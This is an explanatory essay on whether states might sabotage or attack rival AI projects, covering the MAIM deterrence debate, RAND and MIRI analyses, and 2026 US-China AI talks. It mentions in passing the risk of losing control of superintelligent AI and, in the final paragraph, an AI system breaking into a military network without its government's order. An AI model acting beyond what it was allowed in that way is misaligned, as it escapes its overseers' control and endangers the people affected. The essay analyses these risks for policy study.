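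Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from it. This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because a secret programme would also leave little public trace. China may decide that it has to race if American leaders act on the belief that it already is.

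## Attack or accommodate: the debate over preventive action against AI projects

A government that fears its rival's AI project could attack the project instead of racing against it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider how likely that is. They assume rapid progress towards AGI, examine how it would affect the variables that shape the risk of preventive war, and work through three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might end in war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

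### How much depends on belief

The threshold rule for preventive attack, *q* > *C*/(*sV*), suggests why the risk of attack is low and what could raise it. The cost of attacking a nuclear power, *C*, is very high. The chance that an attack would end the programme, *s*, is doubtful, because researchers and copies of software can survive the destruction of a building. The loss the attacker fears, *V*, could range from a modest setback to losing its independence, and nobody can measure it in advance.

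Suppose *C* is 400 and *s* is 0.5. Leaders who expect a loss of 500 should never attack, because *C* is larger than *sV*. Leaders who expect a loss of 1,000 should attack if *q*, the chance of suffering it, is above 80%, and those who expect a loss of 2,000 should attack if *q* is above 40%. Two cabinets with the same intelligence could make opposite decisions because one expects AI to be more powerful, much as the Kennedy and Johnson administrations differed over the Chinese bomb.

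*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, advised on an invented AI crisis. Those who believed that AGI would give an advantage to the first state to build it favoured a more aggressive response. This is some evidence that the belief leads people to favour aggression, but participants brought their own beliefs to the exercise, so those who expected a large advantage may have been more hawkish to begin with.

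The same rule probably explains why a monopolist would be more dangerous than a state that is behind. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to make an attack easier and more effective, whereas a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger enemy over a technology that nobody has seen. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme, which is some reason for caution about this argument. But if other states expect a monopolist to attack them, they have one more reason to act before the monopoly exists.

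Lesser attacks can occur even when the risk of war is low. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The rivalry becomes even less stable if AGI brings "wonder weapons", if the game repeats, or if either side can strike preemptively. Repetition usually makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, so its destabilising effect here may depend on the details of the model.

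### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument about sabotaging AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to threaten any project that seems close to superintelligence, because its owner could use the system to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

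Hendrycks and Khoja explain that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a project before it is finished. They call this preemption, but it would normally be preventive, since the project's owner may have no plan to attack anyone. They answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. This argument works only if the saboteur knows what the project is for, and that may be hard to tell, because a company that wants to sell better software and a state seeking total dominance may build very similar data centres.

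The idea of attacking an AI project slightly predates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce a rule that many states had agreed on, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself whether to attack.

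MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two and breaks the prediction into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential attacker.

1. China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which means that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Delaney gives this a probability of about 70%.
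2. If so, China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about 25% that the whole prediction comes true. His figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
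| China expects this but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row is the most dangerous outcome, and the 25% estimate for MAIM "working" does not show it. These numbers are one analyst's judgement, and small changes to them have a large effect. The 25% would become 39% if each premise were ten percentage points more likely, and 15% if each were ten points less likely. The estimates don't contradict Burdette and Demelash, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and other covert sabotage that would fall well short of war.

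### Would China see the danger?

Before taking preventive action, China would have to notice American progress and conclude that it threatened China's survival. Delaney thinks China is fairly likely to notice, since it has capable spies and American AI companies have weak security. Working out how a new technology will change the balance of power is much harder than tracking it. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can grow into superintelligence, so China might be watching the wrong research. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert to the stakes as American ones.

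The Chinese military studies that Buckley reviewed partly support them. The researchers clearly take American AI seriously, but they fear that it will help the United States target China's missiles better, a far more limited capability than an all-powerful superintelligence would have.

If AI improves too quickly, China may find out too late to act, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Delaney and his colleague Peter Wildeford point out that the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could turn a small lead into a very large one by fully automating its AI research. Even then, the lead might not threaten China's survival if Fearon is right that no state could be confident of disarming a nuclear power.

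### Would China know when to act?

A threat of sabotage needs a line that the holder must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja propose *intelligence recursion* as this line, which they define as AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, tests this idea in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and sets three conditions for a red line. The holder must be unable to take the dangerous step without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the state making the threat must be able to explain it clearly.

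MIRI thinks recursion is a poor line because it comes so late that there may be no time to respond. The share of research that AI does also rises gradually, so a developer can approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. An outsider would have to tell nearly full automation from full automation. An earlier line, based on what a model can do, is no easier to draw. Models improve at many things at once, developers cannot predict exactly what the next model will be able to do, and a model can keep gaining abilities after its main training ends.

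Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also say that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which stay cautious near NATO countries although nobody has said exactly what would get them shot down.

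These examples show that a state can deter without giving an exact threshold. Detecting a recursion would be harder, though, because a blackout is obvious and an aircraft shows up on radar, while a recursion would take place inside a data centre. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the holder has started one in a given year. If the rival's spies detect 90% of real recursions but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, only about a third of their alarms would be genuine.

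Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that states might attack prematurely on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race itself, since poor information would push frightened states towards attack even if nobody had thought of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They want inspections to improve the information. MIRI finds this circular, because the rival needs the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A rival relies less on inspections while leading laboratories remain easy to spy on, so MIRI's objection will become stronger as their security improves.

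### Would China dare?

Delaney thinks China has good reason to hold back from attacking. The United States might retaliate, particularly if it had promised to, and nuclear powers have so far avoided a major direct war. Cyberattacks are already common, but any other peacetime attack on a foreign civilian AI company would break with established practice. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change once governments understand the stakes. During its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, but neither host country had nuclear weapons, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project.

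To limit the risk of escalation, supporters of MAIM want the saboteur to start with small, covert measures and go further only if the holder continues. The holder could judge from each step how worried the saboteur was, and there would be time to negotiate. But Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since the sabotage damages the project either way. This is hard to reconcile with using sabotage as a signal, because a holder that blames a software fault for a failed training run has received no warning, and one that suspects the wrong country may retaliate against it.

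China might also decide that sabotage is unnecessary, because it could catch up by copying or stealing American models. Russia has no such hope of catching up, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise warn that a country with a weak AI industry might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal from them. Better security at American companies would therefore have the drawback of closing off a rival's least violent options.

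### Would sabotage change the holder's mind?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of an attack would persuade a state to halt its AI programme. A state that halted would lose the programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may prefer to carry on and hope the attack fails.

The threat of sabotage can fail to deter a project even when sabotage would probably succeed. In a hypothetical case, finishing the project is worth 100 to the holder, and pursuing it costs 10. If the holder continues, the rival is certain to attempt sabotage, which ends the project with probability *s*. Continuing is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 10 to the holder and stopping is worth 0, so the threat deters only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If the rival would also do 50 worth of damage to other things the holder values, the threshold falls to 40%.

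MIRI expects the saboteur to be drawn in this direction. Sabotaging the project itself is *deterrence by denial*, which makes the holder expect to fail. Damaging other assets is *deterrence by punishment*, which makes the holder worse off even if the project succeeds, and carries a greater risk of war. In several tabletop exercises that MIRI's author saw, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it. These were only a few games with invented rules, but the pattern resembles the mutual sabotage in the RAND model.

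A good offer, like the threat of punishment, could persuade the holder to stop. If the alternative to continuing were a joint slowdown, worth 40 to the holder because China stops too, sabotage would have to work only half the time, without any damage to other assets. Delaney thinks China might agree to this, since a government frightened enough to attack American AI should also be willing to limit its own. He thinks American leaders would accept it more easily if they could present it as a response to their own safety concerns. Hawks in Washington might still see it as surrender, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

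Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping the project. A holder that has to protect itself against attack will have fewer resources for research. The delay alone could also be valuable, because the United States leads China by a few months. A six-month setback could erase that lead, at least if China's own work continued undisturbed and its chip shortage did not hold it back.

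They also argue that a holder which refuses inspections and fortifies its data centres confirms its hostile intentions. This is the weakest part of their reply, because a holder with peaceful aims would fortify too if other countries were threatening to sabotage it. The rival would therefore learn very little.

### Should states want this arrangement?

MAIM might be a good policy even if it poorly predicts how states will behave. Delaney compares three possible futures: sabotage leads to a nuclear war, sabotage leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The best policy depends on how bad the war would be, how much the extra time from a slowdown would improve the odds of controlling superintelligence, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

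Suppose nuclear war and losing control of AI are equally bad, and a shared future is as good as an American one. If a slowdown would raise the chance of keeping control from 50% to 80%, MAIM is the better policy as long as it carries less than a 37.5% risk of nuclear war. If the chance without a slowdown is already 70%, the acceptable risk falls to 12.5%. People who agree about China may therefore still disagree about MAIM because they disagree about how hard it is to control AI.

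The two sides give conflicting practical advice. Supporters of MAIM want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, with data centres far from cities and military sites so that an attack would kill fewer people. Those who would rather the United States race want hardened facilities and a firm promise to retaliate. Research on verification is useful to both sides.

MIRI accepts that states will act against a rival that develops unrestricted AI, but wants much earlier red lines. It suggests drawing them at chip factories or at the concentration of chips in large data centres. Like nuclear reactors, these are far easier for outsiders to see than a recursion. However, the holder would have to give up more, because such limits would also delay useful and fairly harmless AI. Covering so much civilian activity would also create more occasions for dispute.

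In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison has aged badly. They hope that threats will lead governments to allow inspections, but the bombing of Iran left inspectors with less access than before, and a second war followed within a year.

### What *Superpowers and AGI* recommends

In August 2026, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considered the opposite case, in which China is ahead and the United States has to decide whether to intervene. None of its nine recommendations is to bomb Chinese data centres, although the report became notorious as a call to do so. Stokes recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal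 the technology if China gets it first. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and opening diplomatic channels with China.

The talk of bombing comes from the discussion around these recommendations. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader, and on the possibility of bombing data centres. At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reports in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026) that he accepted a strike could lead to all-out war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called the idea reckless.

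Stokes's own analysis gives reasons not to attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If he is right, *V* is smaller than the advocates of prevention assume. He adds that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, so there may be no clear moment to intervene. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

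An exercise could be useful because it might show officials that they would never have good enough evidence to strike. But announcing it has given Chinese planners a reason to hide or disperse their data centres, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor.

### The Chinese response

The sharpest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he proposes that China treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the region and targets in the United States. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. Hu says he hopes to prevent a war. He thinks Washington might risk a strike if it believed that it could destroy the data centres and that China would not retaliate, so he wants to convince Washington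 that China would.

In terms of the threshold rule, Hu is trying to raise *C*. His threat is weak evidence of what China would do, because he wrote as a retired journalist and said officials would not discuss such a confrontation in public. It would also be dangerous to carry out. He suggests hitting the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles, and American commanders might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the warheads were nuclear.

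Other commentators were calmer about American intentions. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) points out that a think tank does not make American policy, but complains that open discussion of a strike poisons the atmosphere. The German technology site WinFuture reports in *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) that Chinese state media likened the idea to terrorism. A proposal for an exercise reached the Chinese public as a proposal for an attack, which illustrates how hard it is to send a limited signal in public.

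### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a holder could avert an attack through denial, punishment or reassurance. In the threshold rule, denial lowers *s*, punishment raises *C* and reassurance lowers *q*.

Suppose the rival expects to lose 1,000 if the holder gets the technology and uses it against the rival, and sees a 50% chance of that happening. It also expects an attack to bring it losses of 200 and to succeed half the time. The rival attacks because 50% is above its threshold of 40%. The holder could prevent this by cutting the attack's chance of success from 50% to 40%, by raising the rival's losses in an attack from 200 to 250, or by persuading the rival that the danger is 40% rather than 50%. Smaller changes to all three would also be enough.

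In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) rely mainly on denial. They want to make the whole system of companies, computers and infrastructure behind American AI more resilient, so that an attack would achieve little and American progress would continue. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

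Their advice is almost the reverse of MAIM's, which is to keep projects vulnerable, and it has the advantage of not depending on what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence. But the nuclear comparison is imperfect. Putting a missile in a protected silo reassured the other side to some extent, because the missile's owner felt less pressure to fire first, whereas a protected AI project could keep growing until it threatened the other side's survival. Resilience would then take away the rival's means of stopping the project without removing its reason to try. The rival might even attack before the protection was complete, as Israel struck Osirak before the reactor started up. Rideout is safer if resilience arrives gradually on both sides, or if AI never brings the kind of dominance that would justify an attack.

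Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes relies on reassurance. Such promises are hard to believe, but they do not have to prevent an attack on their own. In the example above, a modest fall in *q* is enough to prevent one, and resilience could provide some of the protection that the promises do not.

### The talks of autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI directly. Presidents Trump and Xi raised it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes and Remler (2026) had argued earlier that month for talks on military AI, partly because the United States would look responsible even if China walked out. 愛傳媒, citing Reuters, reported that by early September the two sides were preparing their first formal dialogue on AI safety, with AI-driven cyberattacks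 on the agenda. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after the two presidents met again that month.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for AI to stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

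Requiring human involvement would reduce the risk of automated systems starting a war by themselves, but it would not rule out a preventive attack. A president could decide to strike a data centre after weeks of discussion and still meet the requirement. In these accounts, neither government promises to leave the other's AI projects alone or offers a way to check how far those projects have progressed.

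The incident channel could help most when an AI system does something its government did not order. If a Chinese system broke into an American military network, Beijing could call at once, explain what had happened and offer technical evidence. Suspected sabotage is a harder case. If an American training run failed and Washington asked whether China was responsible, a guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one. The call would help only if China could offer something a saboteur could not or would not provide, such as access to the suspected system's records.
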